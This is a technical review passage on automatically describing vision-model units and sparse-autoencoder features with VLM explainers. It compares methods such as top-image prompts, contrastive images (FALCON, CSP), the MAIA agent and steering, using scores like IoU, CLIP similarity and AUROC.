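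Colours score lowest on both automatic measures. Their CLIP score is less than one point above the random baseline, compared with almost six points for objects. The measures may partly explain this, because Grounding DINO detects objects and "red" is not an object. Still, the scores provide little evidence that the pipeline describes colour features correctly. This gap is considerable because Zhang and colleagues report that features for colours, shapes and patterns are numerous in LLaVA-NeXT and active on most images. In one joyful picture, the "happy" feature ranked only 78th by activation, behind many of these simpler features.

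They repeated the evaluation with SAEs at three depths of LLaVA-NeXT, on 100 features. The average IoU was .30 at the 8th layer, .31 at the 25th and .40 at the 32nd. The figure for the 25th layer is well above the .20 in the main experiment, so the score seems to depend considerably on the SAE and the choice of features.

### What direct viewing keeps

The LLaVA explainer is given all five pictures to find their common property, while a caption-based summarizer has only the captions. Stripes, for example, remain visible to the explainer even if they are an unremarkable part of each picture.

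Zhang and colleagues found one feature described as responding to the word "Barcelona" on street signs and another described as responding to "Los" on traffic signs. An ordinary captioner would often write only "a street sign", and a summarizer could not recover the word from that caption.

The explainer may not use all this information. VLMs learn largely from captions and from questions about what a picture shows, so their training gives them more examples of naming objects than of finding a curve that five regions share. This could lead the explainer to give an object name where a visual property fits better. The results can't show how often this happens, because the six types classify the descriptions and not the features. A texture feature that the explainer wrongly described as "baskets" would count as an object.

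The explainer also gets no images that activate the feature weakly, so it has no evidence of whether a narrower description is needed. Paired grids with contrastive images address this. The black masks also hide the surroundings completely, whereas a heatmap would leave them visible.

Little direct evidence so far shows that skipping the captions improves the descriptions, and Bai and colleagues saw no clear gain from GPT-4o in Describe-and-Dissect. Lad and colleagues used captions because of trouble with comparing many images. Five images may be few enough to avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number.

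### Features that also respond to words

The pipeline gives the explainer only images, but a feature in LLaVA-NeXT may also respond to text. To find out more, Zhang and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT by fixing a feature at a high value while the model wrote an answer.

One feature was active on pictures of chairs. Steering it while asking for a story made the model write about a chairman. Steering a feature for keys and keychains led to a story about developing analytic software. "Chair" is a fair description of the pictures, but the feature's effect on the text seems to follow the word "chair", which has other meanings. A description based on photographs couldn't have predicted that effect.

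Zhang and colleagues also used steering to test the descriptions without relying on the exemplars. They showed the model a plain white picture, asked what it could see, and steered 100 features whose descriptions named objects. Only 11 of them changed the answer. For selected cases, GPT-4 rated the relevance of the answers to the descriptions at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 2.02 for a random selection. When steering changed the answer, the new answer usually agreed with the description. The 89 failures are not evidence that the descriptions were wrong, because a feature may be too weak to change an answer on its own, or other features may counteract it.

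### Predicting where neurons are active

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* covers text as well as images. It studies 352,256 ordinary neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, without an SAE. The researchers ran 23,000 photographs, each with a detailed written description, through the model and kept the 50 samples that activated each neuron most strongly.

They used these 50 samples to sort the neurons. A sample counts as visual if more than four image positions have an activation above 2, and as textual if more than two words have an activation above 3. It can be both or neither. A neuron's probability of being visual is the share of its samples that are visual only, and likewise for the other types.

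| Type of neuron | Share of neurons with a probability above 80% |
|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% |
| Text | 14.2% |
| Mixed | 5.5% |
| Neither | 5.7% |

About 69% of the neurons therefore don't clearly belong to any type. The clear cases still show which neurons someone can describe from images alone. One mixed neuron is active on pictures of doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts". For such a neuron, the explainer GPT-4o receives the images and a list of words with their activations.

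The images are dimmed according to activation, so the most active patches are the clearest. This is a graded version of Zhang and colleagues' mask. In one example, GPT-4o first received five undimmed photographs of rooms and described the neuron as responding to "indoor settings or rooms". With the dimmed versions, it described "things related to lamps". GPT-4o evidently recognized the lamps in both cases but needed the dimming to identify which part of each image activated the neuron.

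To score a description, the researchers predicted activations from it, as Chiaburu and colleagues did for their dictionary features. They first tried having GPT-4o predict each patch's activation, but it wasn't good enough at locating things in a picture. They then used Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation model, to mark the regions that match the description. Marked patches get a predicted activation of 1 and all others get 0. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations.

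This limits the score even for a perfect description. Suppose a neuron has activations of 10, 4 and 2 on three patches of a lamp and 0 on three patches of wall. If Grounded SAM 2 marks exactly the three lamp patches, the correlation is .74, because the predictions can't reflect the differences in activation between the lamp patches.

The actual scores were much lower. The researchers tested 800 neurons of each clear type. They used five top images to describe each neuron and five others from the top 20 to score the description. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write descriptions from five random samples.

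| Neurons | LLaVA 1.5, top samples | LLaVA 1.5, random samples | InternVL 2.5, top samples | InternVL 2.5, random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | .160 | .140 | .148 | .132 |
| Text | .240 | .149 | .194 | .104 |
| Mixed | .235 | .175 | .185 | .154 |

For visual neurons, descriptions from the top images were barely better than descriptions from random ones. The same was true in InternVL 2.5, a VLM from another family. This baseline is harder to beat than Zhang and colleagues', because the random images are used to write the description, which is still scored on top images. The random images are also dimmed according to the neuron's activation, so they give GPT-4o some information if the neuron is active at all. Even so, a difference of .02 suggests that GPT-4o extracts little from a visual neuron's top images, that Grounded SAM 2 can't turn the descriptions into good predictions,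 or that many of these neurons have no simple description. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some descriptions are worded as if the neuron responded to text, which may make the simulator's task harder. GPT-4o described one neuron as responding to "words related to roads, pathways, or walkways" and another as responding to "references to food", though both were chosen because they respond to images and hardly to words. The wording probably comes from the prompt, which adapts one that Bills and colleagues wrote for a text-only model and includes a similar phrase in its worked examples. Grounded SAM 2 still found the right regions in these cases, with scores of .31 to .60 on individual images, but these examples were hand-picked and score far above the average.

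### When the explainer can't read the pictures

GPT-4o can recognize a lamp, so it only has to find out that the lamp matters, but it may not recognize the relevant thing in a specialized image. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, faced this problem with MAIRA-2, a VLM that writes reports on chest X-rays. They also used GPT-4o as the explainer, but replaced each X-ray with the placeholder "<image>" because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4-series models read X-rays.

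The SAE has 16,384 features and was applied to the middle layer of MAIRA-2. For each feature, GPT-4o received 50 passages from the model's input and output, half with high activation and half with none, and explained the difference. In a second step, GPT-4o predicted from the description whether the feature was active in each of up to 200 new passages. The score was F1, so this test covers both active and inactive examples.

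Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above .75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below .5, which Bouzid and colleagues treat as chance. The true share of poor descriptions may be higher, because when half of the passages are active, a description so general that GPT-4o always answers "yes" has an F1 of .67 (precision .5, recall 1). Recall was consistently higher than precision, and Bouzid and colleagues conclude that the descriptions tend to be unspecific. Seventeen features shared the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of .50.

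The best descriptions name things radiologists write in their reports. "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" scored .97, and a feature for the word "however" scored .93. GPT-4o can't tell from text alone whether the first feature responds to a raised diaphragm in the X-ray or to a sentence about one. If a feature responds to a faint shadow that no report mentions, GPT-4o can't name it from the text.

The missing X-rays are probably not the only reason for the low scores. When Bouzid and colleagues added the findings section of the radiologist's report, which roughly describes the image, the number of interpretable features did not increase, though they point out that the passages often already contained part of this text. The way they collected activations may matter too. They kept only the last position of each X-ray, to avoid having to interpret an incomplete image. As a result, most of the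 data concerned words, with at most three of the roughly 219 positions in an average sample coming from images. This also left no activation map to show a better explainer where in the X-ray a feature was active. They later discovered that they had accidentally reversed the order of the SAE's feature groups, which seems to have made its features slightly less interpretable.

Withholding the X-rays was probably still sensible. An explainer that misreads an image can produce a specific, convincing description, and someone without medical training couldn't detect the error. The limits of a text-only explainer are at least easy to state. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using a VLM that is good at radiology, though they note that few are available. The LLaVA pipeline would need the same replacement, since its 72-billion-parameter explainer isn't an X-ray specialist either.

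Even a description with a high F1 may not predict what a feature does. Steering the feature described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone", which scored .86, almost never had the expected effect. It changed unrelated content in more than half of the reports, in one case adding a collapsed lung to the report.

### Labels that serve only to sort features

Some researchers now use such descriptions as an intermediate step in an automated system, where no person has to read them. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronEye*, use them to improve a VLM's answers about images. They trained an SAE on the eighth layer of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, and discarded features that were active on fewer than three images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a VLM from Anthropic, then wrote a short label for each remaining feature based on its top-activating image regions.

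An algorithm then grouped the features into 64 clusters by the similarity of their labels. When someone asks a question about a picture, NeuronEye selects the five clusters that seem most relevant, finds the patches where their features are most active and strengthens that information in the model. For example, if the question is whether all players are wearing black shirts, it selects clusters that are active on clothing and bodies.

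The labels are no longer needed once the clusters exist, but they still affect which clusters NeuronEye selects. A language model used descriptions of the clusters to decide which ones were relevant to each of 5,000 training questions, and NeuronEye learned from these decisions. A bad label can put a feature in the wrong cluster and make that cluster's description misleading.

Yan and colleagues don't report any direct check of whether the labels fit their features. They did verify by hand about 20% of the language model's decisions about which clusters fit a question, but they don't give the error rate they found. The other evidence for the labels is example images and the system's results.

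On CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth, distance and spatial relations, NeuronEye raised accuracy from 78.5% to 81.6%. Part of that gain comes from a later processing step. In an ablation without that step, clusters based on the labels gave 80.9%, while randomly assigned clusters gave 78.6%, almost the same as the unmodified model. The labels must therefore contain some useful information about which features belong together.

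They could contain it without being accurate, though. The SAE has about 115,000 features before filtering, so a cluster could hold well over a thousand, and a moderate number of wrong labels would make little difference. If Claude described every feature for snow as "winter sports", they would still end up in one cluster. Clusters built without labels, for example from how often features are active on the same patches, might work just as well, but Yan and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

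On medical images, NeuronEye lowered the model's accuracy from 65.3% to 63.1%. Yan and colleagues think their SAE and clusters, which come from everyday photographs, lack medical concepts. Claude also used those photographs to label the features, so a feature that responds to something in a scan would have been labeled after whatever household object activated it.

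## Prompting with similar images that do not activate the unit

Suppose all of a unit's top images show a dog on grass. The unit may respond to dogs, to grass, or only to the two together, and a VLM that sees nothing but these images can't tell which. As with the cats in cartons, more pictures of the same kind don't help. Other pictures do:

| Image | Dog unit | Grass unit | Dog-on-grass unit |
|---|---|---|---|
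| Dog on grass | high | high | high |
| Dog on sand | high | low | low |
| Grass without a dog | low | high | low |

Suppose a unit's top images show dogs on grass. The unit might detect dogs, grass, or only dogs on grass. If a picture of a dog on sand leaves it inactive, "dog" can't be the right description. A picture of grass without a dog can then separate the other two possibilities. A picture of a cat on a sofa would be useless, because it would leave all three kinds of unit inactive. A good contrastive image therefore has a lot in common with a top image but activates the unit weakly.

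### FALCON deletes the words that similar images share

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presents FALCON, an early system that uses contrastive images. FALCON mainly describes units in a model's final representation, each of which has one value per image.

1. FALCON runs the ImageNet validation set through the subject model and keeps the images on which the unit exceeds a high threshold.
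2. GradCAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which parts of an image raise the unit's value, locates the active region. FALCON crops the image to that region.
3. CLIP compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned images, and selects the five that fit best.
4. FALCON splits these captions into words and short phrases and scores each one.
5. It finds similar images with low activation, captions them too, and deletes their words from the list.

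The score of a word w is an average over the n crops:

score(w) = (1/n) Σ_q max_p C_qp(w)

Here C_qp(w) is the CLIP similarity between crop q and its p-th caption if that caption contains w, and 0 otherwise. For example, if two of three crops have a caption containing w, with similarities of .33 and .30, the word scores (.33 + .30 + 0) / 3 = .21. FALCON keeps words that score above .08.

An image j counts as similar but weakly activating if

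a_j < ε and h_j · h_μ ≥ 0.7

where a_j is the unit's value on the image and ε is the unit's average value. The vector h_j holds the values of all the model's other units on the image, and h_μ is the average of these vectors over the top images. So similarity depends on the subject model's own representation, with the unit in question left out.

One unit's top images show komondors, dogs with long white cords of hair. The highest-scoring words are "white" (.37), "dog" (.30), "shaggy" (.29), "coat" (.26), "komondor" (.20) and "corded" (.16). The contrastive images also show white dogs, so FALCON deletes "white" and "dog" and keeps the other four words.

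If an image of a white dog doesn't activate the unit, then being a white dog is not enough to activate it. The dog may still matter, since the unit might not respond to a corded mop either. Deleting every word that describes a non-activating image could leave a dog-on-grass unit with no label, because a dog on sand removes "dog" and an empty lawn removes "grass". Bouanani and colleagues similarly object that a word may be partly relevant, and that deleting it can make the remaining label less accurate.

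FALCON produces a set of words rather than a sentence because it borrows captions that people wrote for other pictures. A complete caption often mentions things that aren't in the crop, so words that recur across many crops are more reliable. FALCON also scores and deletes words individually, which discards the relations between them. From "grass" and "animal", for example, a reader couldn't tell whether the unit activates only when both are present. Bai and colleagues note that FALCON's vocabulary is open but that, unlike MILAN, it can't generate descriptions.

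Cropping favours local concepts, because CLIP receives only part of the photograph. For the unit that responds to grass near animals, the captions may never mention an animal. FALCON doesn't crop the contrastive images, so their captions can describe the whole scene. Words for the surroundings are therefore unlikely to get onto the list and likely to be removed if they do. This works well for a unit that responds to the side of an ambulance, where the contrastive images showed similar vehicles and the words "ambulance" and "side" remained, but less well for a unit that responds to kitchens or beaches.

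FALCON also covers few units. Kalibhat and colleagues describe a unit only if its activation is more than 16 standard deviations above the mean on more than ten images. Only 0.68% of the final 2,048 units in a supervised ResNet50 qualify, or about 14. In six self-supervised models, the share ranges from 6% to 26%. In *CoSy*, FALCON could describe units only in layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet18.

For the remaining units, Kalibhat and colleagues look for groups that are active on the same images. One unit in DINO activates on rockets and morel mushrooms, and another on fly agarics and corals. The images that activate both units show morels. This extends FALCON to more of the model, but the resulting words describe a combination of units.

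In a study of 115 units, people saw both the top and the contrastive images and picked the explanation that fitted only the top ones. They chose FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, MILAN's description 13.5% and Network Dissection's label 0.1%. However, FALCON had used the same contrastive images to delete words, while the other two methods had no access to them. Kalibhat and colleagues also don't compare FALCON with and without the deletion step, so it is unclear how much of FALCON's lead comes from the contrastive images.

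### A weakly activating partner for each top image

In April 2026, Bouanani and colleagues again used contrastive images to describe single units, in a method called Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP). CSP uses the images first to help a VLM propose labels and then to choose among them.

Each top image gets its own partner:

x⁻_k = argmax ⟨φ(x⁺_k), φ(x)⟩, over all images x with a(x) < μ

Here x⁺_k is the k-th top image, φ(x) is the CLIP vector of image x, a(x) is the unit's activation on x, and μ is the unit's mean activation over the probe dataset. Among the images that activate the unit less than average, the partner is the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the top image.

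In an invented example, the top image shows a dog on grass, and μ is 0.8 for both a grass unit and a dog unit.

| Candidate | Similarity to top image | Activation of grass unit | Activation of dog unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog on grass | .95 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Dog on sand | .88 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Cow on grass | .84 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Cat on a sofa | .60 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The two units share a top image but get different partners. The grass unit's partner is the dog on sand, which rules out the label "dog", and the dog unit's partner is the cow on grass, which rules out "grass". However, the rule treats an activation of 0.79 the same as 0, so a partner may still contain a weak version of what the unit responds to.

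The VLM receives two grids of nine images, one with the top images and one with their partners. It must name three concepts "present in all Image-1 images and absent from Image-2 images", in at most four words each. Allowing phrases gives this approach an advantage over FALCON's deletion. "Dog on grass" is still valid if the second grid contains a dog on sand and an empty lawn, because neither image shows a dog on grass. The VLM isn't told that the images come in pairs, so it has to compare the grids as wholes.

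Bouanani and colleagues tested the prompt on 200 dictionary features from a CLIP image encoder, using photographs from MS COCO. The explainers were versions of InternVL, a family of open VLMs, with 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters. For comparison, they also gave the explainers only the first grid and asked for three concepts shared by all its images.

| Measure | Top images only | Both grids |
|---|---|---|
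| Average length of a label | 10.7 characters | 13.1 characters |
| Different labels among 600 | 390 | 529 |

The labels became more varied, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. Their CLIP similarity to the top images rose by only 1.0%, and their similarity to the non-activating images fell by only 0.6%. The correlation between a unit's activations and SigLIP's scores for the label on held-out photographs is better evidence of accuracy. This correlation rose significantly for all but one of the InternVL versions, and by more than 18% for the largest InternVL3 model.

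For one feature, the top images showed women in various settings, and the similar images that did not activate it showed mostly men. Labels based on both grids consistently named women, while labels based on the top images alone also described what the people were doing.

The VLM received 18 images in one condition and nine in the other, and Bouanani and colleagues don't report a control in which the second grid holds random weakly activating images. This control would show whether the images in the second grid have to be similar to the top-activating ones or whether any second grid makes the labels more specific.

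### From candidate labels to one label

The second stage extends SemanticLens, a method that averages the CLIP vectors of a unit's top images and picks the label with the closest text vector. CSP first subtracts from each top image what it has in common with its partner:

v_k = φ(x⁺_k) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺_k), φ(x⁻_k)⟩ φ(x⁻_k)

Setting γ = 1 removes all of the shared part, and γ = 0.5 removes half. In a simplified case with one direction for cartons and one for cats, a top image might have the vector (.6, .8) and its partner, a cat without a carton, the vector (0, 1). The original vector is closer to "cat". Subtraction gives (.6, 0) for γ = 1 and (.6, .4) for γ = 0.5, which are both closer to "carton". CSP then adds up the vectors, weighted by activation, and picks the label closest to the sum.

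Bouanani and colleagues tested this on 200 units from each of four sources, with 30 image pairs per unit. The label list contained the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. In some tests it also included labels written by the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3. The table shows the mean activation on images generated from the chosen label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on the probe dataset.

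| Source of units | SemanticLens, class names | CSP, class names | CSP, with VLM labels from top images | CSP, with VLM labels from both grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 35.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet50 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| TopK SAE | 50.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Vanilla SAE | 29.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Contrastive images help more here with choosing a label than with writing one. On average, subtracting the partners adds 5.2 points, the VLM's labels from top images add 3.0, and showing the VLM the partners as well adds only 1.1. The 1.1-point gain is statistically significant with all units pooled, but almost all of it comes from the ResNet50 and the TopK SAE.

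CSP's advantage is also smaller on real photographs. With VLM labels from both grids, the correlation between activations and SigLIP's scores averaged .257 for CSP, .248 for SemanticLens and .283 for Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, which use the whole activation range. CSP seems to be best at finding labels for what activates a unit most.

For the spiderweb feature, the non-activating images showed spiders and insects without cobwebs, and CSP chose "spider web", while the other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". For another feature, CSP chose "animals in snow" when the VLM had seen only the top images. With labels from both grids, it chose "snow-covered ground", and the activation on generated images rose from .73 to .93. But better candidates don't guarantee a better choice. On the same feature, SemanticLens switched from "winter activity" to "sled dog", and the activation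 fell from .78 to .26.

Subtraction can also remove too much. For an elephant feature, the partners were other animals from the same habitat, so CSP suppressed what animals have in common and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

Bouanani and colleagues also tried a softer version of FALCON's deletion. This version subtracts a label's similarity to the non-activating partner images from its similarity to the top-activating images. With class names only, it scored 29.6 on the ResNet50 and 53.4 on the TopK SAE, above SemanticLens but below CSP.

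### A case study on skin lesions

The case study uses a CLIP model for dermatology and ISIC 2019, a dataset of about 25,000 close-up images of skin lesions. Bouanani and colleagues described 64 dictionary features, using 16 image pairs for each. GPT-5.2 wrote the candidate labels because the VLMs from the earlier experiments tended to write generic, non-medical ones. There was no suitable image generator, so the only score is the correlation between activations and a dermatology model's ratings of the label.

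| Method | Eight diagnoses only | With labels from top images | With labels from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | .215 | .228 | .229 |
| SemanticLens | .183 | .160 | .200 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | .122 | .181 | .216 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | .167 | .216 | .253 |

Labels from both sets raised the score by an average of 35% over the diagnoses alone, compared with 13% for labels from only the top images. Much of the 35% average comes from CSP, which started very low. The best result, .253, is about one standard error above CLIP-Dissect's .229. Bouanani and colleagues found that γ = 0.5 gave the best score on these features, so the setting may be partly tuned to this test.

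Full subtraction did poorly because the two sets of images were so alike, with an average CLIP similarity of .96. For two vectors of length 1 with that similarity, removing the shared part leaves a vector of length √(1 − .96²), or .28. This removes most of the useful information, and small accidental differences make up more of what remains.

The partner images still helped with some features. For one feature, several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. The partner images were the same kind of close-up, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. No dermatologist assessed the labels, and Bouanani and colleagues say that fields such as dermatology need expert evaluation.

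### When the partners mislead

CSP always returns the most similar weakly activating image, even when the probe dataset has no close match. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass, all dog pictures activate a grass unit, and the nearest partner may be a cat on a sofa. That image lacks both the dog and the grass, so it doesn't help the VLM tell which of the two activates the unit. Readers might still trust the label more because the method used contrastive images. Reporting the similarity of each pair would reveal the problem.

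Because FALCON uses a fixed limit of 0.7, it sometimes finds no contrastive image and so deletes nothing, as for one group of units that Kalibhat and colleagues show. This always happens when the top images differ a lot. If their representations have an average similarity of 0.4, the average vector h_μ has a length of at most about 0.67 for eleven images, and less for more, so no image can reach 0.7.

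The similarity model can safely miss the property that activates the unit, but it has to represent a misleading property to find a weakly activating image that shares it. Suppose the top-activating images show dogs on grass, and CLIP represents dogs well but barely represents the ground they stand on. If the unit responds to grass, the nearest weakly activating image is a dog on another surface, which is ideal. If the unit responds to dogs, the nearest one may be a wolf on snow. That image lacks grass as well as a dog, so the VLM can still answer "grass".

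Unlike the first stage, the second also requires CLIP to represent what the unit responds to. If it doesn't, a top image and its partner have almost the same vector, and subtracting one from the other leaves mostly noise. The VLM can fail similarly if it can't detect the difference between the grids. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares its embedding model's blind spots, but they don't test it on properties that CLIP is known to miss.

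**Several unrelated meanings.** One unit in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. CSP might pair a dog's face with a dog seen from behind, and a cupcake with a loaf of bread. These are good matches, but the prompt requires concepts present in all the top images, and neither "dog face" nor "cupcake" is. The VLM has to break this rule or name something vague that both share. Grouping the top images first, as Ji and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

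FALCON's set of words is an advantage here because "face" and "cupcake" could both stay on the list. A word with a CLIP similarity of .3 scores above .08 if it appears in the captions of just over a quarter of the crops. Finding contrastive images would be harder, because h_μ averages over dogs and cupcakes, and few pictures resemble both.

### MAIA makes its own comparison images

If the probe dataset has no dog on sand, an image generator can draw one. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues presented MAIA, an agent built on the VLM GPT-4V, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). It usually starts from a unit's top 15 images, then writes small programs that generate or edit pictures and measure the unit's response. It can, for example, replace the dog in a picture with a cat without changing the grass. In an experiment described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance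 automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased a neuron's response.

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 units from each of three models. They tested each description on new images that should activate the unit if the description is right, and on others that should not. On a ResNet152, the images that should activate the unit had an average activation of 3.50 for MAIA and 2.99 for MILAN, while those that should not averaged 1.33 and 1.42. Nearly all of MAIA's gain came from the last block. They also built 85 artificial units with known meanings, including some that respond to either of two things and some that respond to one thing only when it appears beside another. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons.

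In another test, which closely resembles the problem of the dog on grass, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures in which each of four dog breeds mostly appeared against its own background. MAIA examined 50 units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only these units correctly identified the breed in 83.7% of pictures with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 75.7% for a classifier that used 22 units selected by a standard statistical method.

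MAIA depends on its image tools, which sometimes fail to follow instructions, especially unusual ones such as replacing a person with a vase. It can also stop testing too early. In one case, MAIA gave an overly specific description after a single underwater picture activated a unit more than any of the top images did. The experiments also take many more steps than a single prompt. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label dictionary features, lets the agent work for 25 rounds before asking for its conclusion.

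## Masks, heatmaps and steering compared on the same features

Zhang and colleagues hid everything outside a feature's active region, while *From Activation to Intervention* used a colour overlay. The two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the marking method. Ferrando and colleagues tried masks and heatmaps on the same dictionary features, with the same explainer and the same scores. They also wrote descriptions without any photographs by using steering, which Zhang and colleagues had used to test descriptions.

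### Five images, marked in two ways

The features come from the vision encoders of two VLMs, Gemma 3 and the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3. Ferrando and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder, and another on a layer three quarters of the way through Gemma's encoder. They trained the SAEs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 25 active features allowed at each position. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 described the features from Gemma's encoder, and InternVL3 described those from its own.

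For each feature, the VLM received the five images with the highest mean activation. The masked version hides every patch where the feature is inactive and shows the remaining patches equally clearly, however weak the activation. The heatmap version leaves the whole image visible and overlays the active region in green, which also shows the VLM how strong the activation is.

The mask and heatmap prompts are nearly identical. Both ask the VLM for one sentence about the element highlighted in all the images and tell it to favour a general interpretation. The mask prompt also tells it to ignore the pixelated look, and the heatmap prompt tells it to ignore the green.

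The IoU and CLIP scores in the table use each feature's top five images from a fresh set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The AUROC and mean activation use images generated from the descriptions with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The activations are raw values, so they can be compared only within one SAE.

| SAE | Marking | IoU | CLIP score | AUROC | Activation on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
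| Gemma 3, middle layer | Masks | .211 | .190 | .723 | .330 |
| Gemma 3, middle layer | Heatmaps | .198 | .187 | .791 | .364 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Masks | .194 | .188 | .782 | 1.453 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | Heatmaps | .186 | .187 | .857 | 1.609 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Masks | .224 | .199 | .768 | .187 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | Heatmaps | .201 | .187 | .775 | .183 |

On Gemma's features, masks lead on IoU and CLIP score, and heatmaps lead on both scores from generated images. On InternVL3's features, the two methods score nearly the same on generated images, and masks still lead on the other two scores. Ferrando and colleagues tested differences between their description methods for statistical significance, but did not test masks against heatmaps.

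### Why the scores disagree

IoU and the CLIP score may favour masks because both use the feature's own mask. An explainer given masked images works from the same kind of picture that the CLIP score uses, and it has little chance to name things outside the region that IoU counts. This is an inference from how the scores work. One could test it by checking whether masks still lead when the CLIP score is computed on whole images.

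Generated images may have the opposite bias. Suppose a feature responds to branches, and its top images all show birds on branches. In one photograph, the branches cover 20 cells of the grid, the bird covers another 10, and the feature is active on 16 of the branch cells. The description "branches" gets an IoU of 16/20, or .80. For "a bird on a branch", the segmentation model may also mark the bird, which would lower the IoU to 16/30, or .53. Stable Diffusion generates a branch from either description, though, so both sets of images can activate the feature. A heatmap description that wrongly adds the bird would therefore lose little on AUROC.

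Heatmaps may also have a real advantage because they show the whole picture, which is easier to recognize than scattered patches and includes context a feature may depend on, such as the animals near a patch of grass. Ease of recognition could also explain why the two VLMs differ. If the masks follow the encoders' grids, which have 4,096 positions for Gemma and 256 for InternVL3, each visible patch covers 16 times as much of the picture in InternVL3, so its masked images may be easier to recognize. This is only a guess, because the two VLMs differ in many other ways.

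### Steering on a blank image

To describe a feature by steering, Ferrando and colleagues give the VLM a completely white image. When the encoder reaches the layer on which they trained the SAE, they change its activations h at every position j:

h_j ← h_j + α · d

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. If the activations at one position were (1, 2, 0), the direction (0, .6, .8) and α = 5, the new activations would be (1, 5, 4). The remaining layers of the encoder process the changed activations as usual, and the language model receives the result as if it came from a picture. In the prompt, Ferrando and colleagues tell the model that the image highlights an element and ask it to describe that element. They chose α using 500 validation features and got similar results when they replaced the white image with a black one or random noise.

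A description from top images says what activates a feature, while a steering description says how the rest of the VLM interprets the feature's direction. The two can differ, as with the LLaVA feature that was active on pictures of chairs but made the model write about a chairman. This may be one reason steering does worse on generated images, where its AUROC was .675 for Gemma's middle layer and .655 for InternVL3, below both masks and heatmaps. Its IoU was about as high as that of masks, at .211 and .220.

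Steering also requires the subject encoder to be part of a VLM, because the feature's direction has to pass through the layers that normally process it. Steering therefore can't describe a unit in a standalone image classifier, and a separate explainer such as GPT-4o can't replace the VLM.

The VLM may also describe something that the feature did not cause. To check this, Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt and the white image without steering. The models with 4 and 12 billion parameters correctly described a blank white space, but the 27-billion-parameter model, which wrote the descriptions in the main experiment, described a stylized bird in flight. The prompt may have contributed to this error by stating that the image highlights something. If a feature's direction has little effect on the VLM, the steering description could therefore be a bird whatever the feature represents,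 and "bird" is a believable label for a feature trained on ImageNet. Even so, steering descriptions improved on all four scores as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

As a stricter control, Ferrando and colleagues took 1,000 features from Gemma's middle layer, replaced each feature's direction with an unrelated one, and scored the resulting description as if it described the original feature.

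| Direction added | IoU | CLIP score | AUROC | Activation on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | .204 | .186 | .691 | .353 |
| Random, same length | .149 | .179 | .439 | .008 |
| Another feature's | .138 | .161 | .448 | .008 |

Steering descriptions therefore contain real information about the feature. The control also gives the scores a baseline, which Zhang and colleagues' random images could not provide. A description of something irrelevant still gets an IoU of about .14, perhaps because features are often active on the main object of a photograph and the segmentation model marks that object for many different phrases. Against this baseline, small differences in IoU matter more than they seem to. In Gemma's middle layer, masks beat heatmaps by .013, which is about a quarter of the difference in IoU between steering with a random direction and steering with the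 feature's own. The CLIP score hardly differs between real descriptions and random ones, so differences of a few thousandths on it are weak evidence.

Steering seems most useful for features that are hard to identify from photographs. Ferrando and colleagues searched the descriptions and found one feature in Gemma's encoder for blurred backgrounds that create a sense of depth, and another for long lines that converge in the distance. Earlier researchers had reported depth and perspective features as unique to DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Ferrando and colleagues call their finding anecdotal, but it illustrates the kind of property that top images can obscure, because an explainer would have little to recognize in five masked images of blurred background.

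A description from steering can also help check one from top images. The more similar the two descriptions of a feature were, the better the one from top images scored, except on Gemma's CLIP score. Agreement may partly identify features that are easy to describe by any method, but it still helps show which labels to trust.

Steering also takes less compute. For Gemma, the VLM processes one image per feature instead of five, which is about a fifth of the work by Ferrando and colleagues' formula. Top images also require a run over the probe dataset, although the formula overstates the compute for this run by including the whole VLM for every probe image, when only the encoder's layers up to the SAE have to run.

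### How often a background becomes an animal

One of Ferrando and colleagues' examples shows contextual bias. The VLM produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from a feature's top images. Under steering of the same feature, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The birds were probably in the photographs because birds sit on branches.

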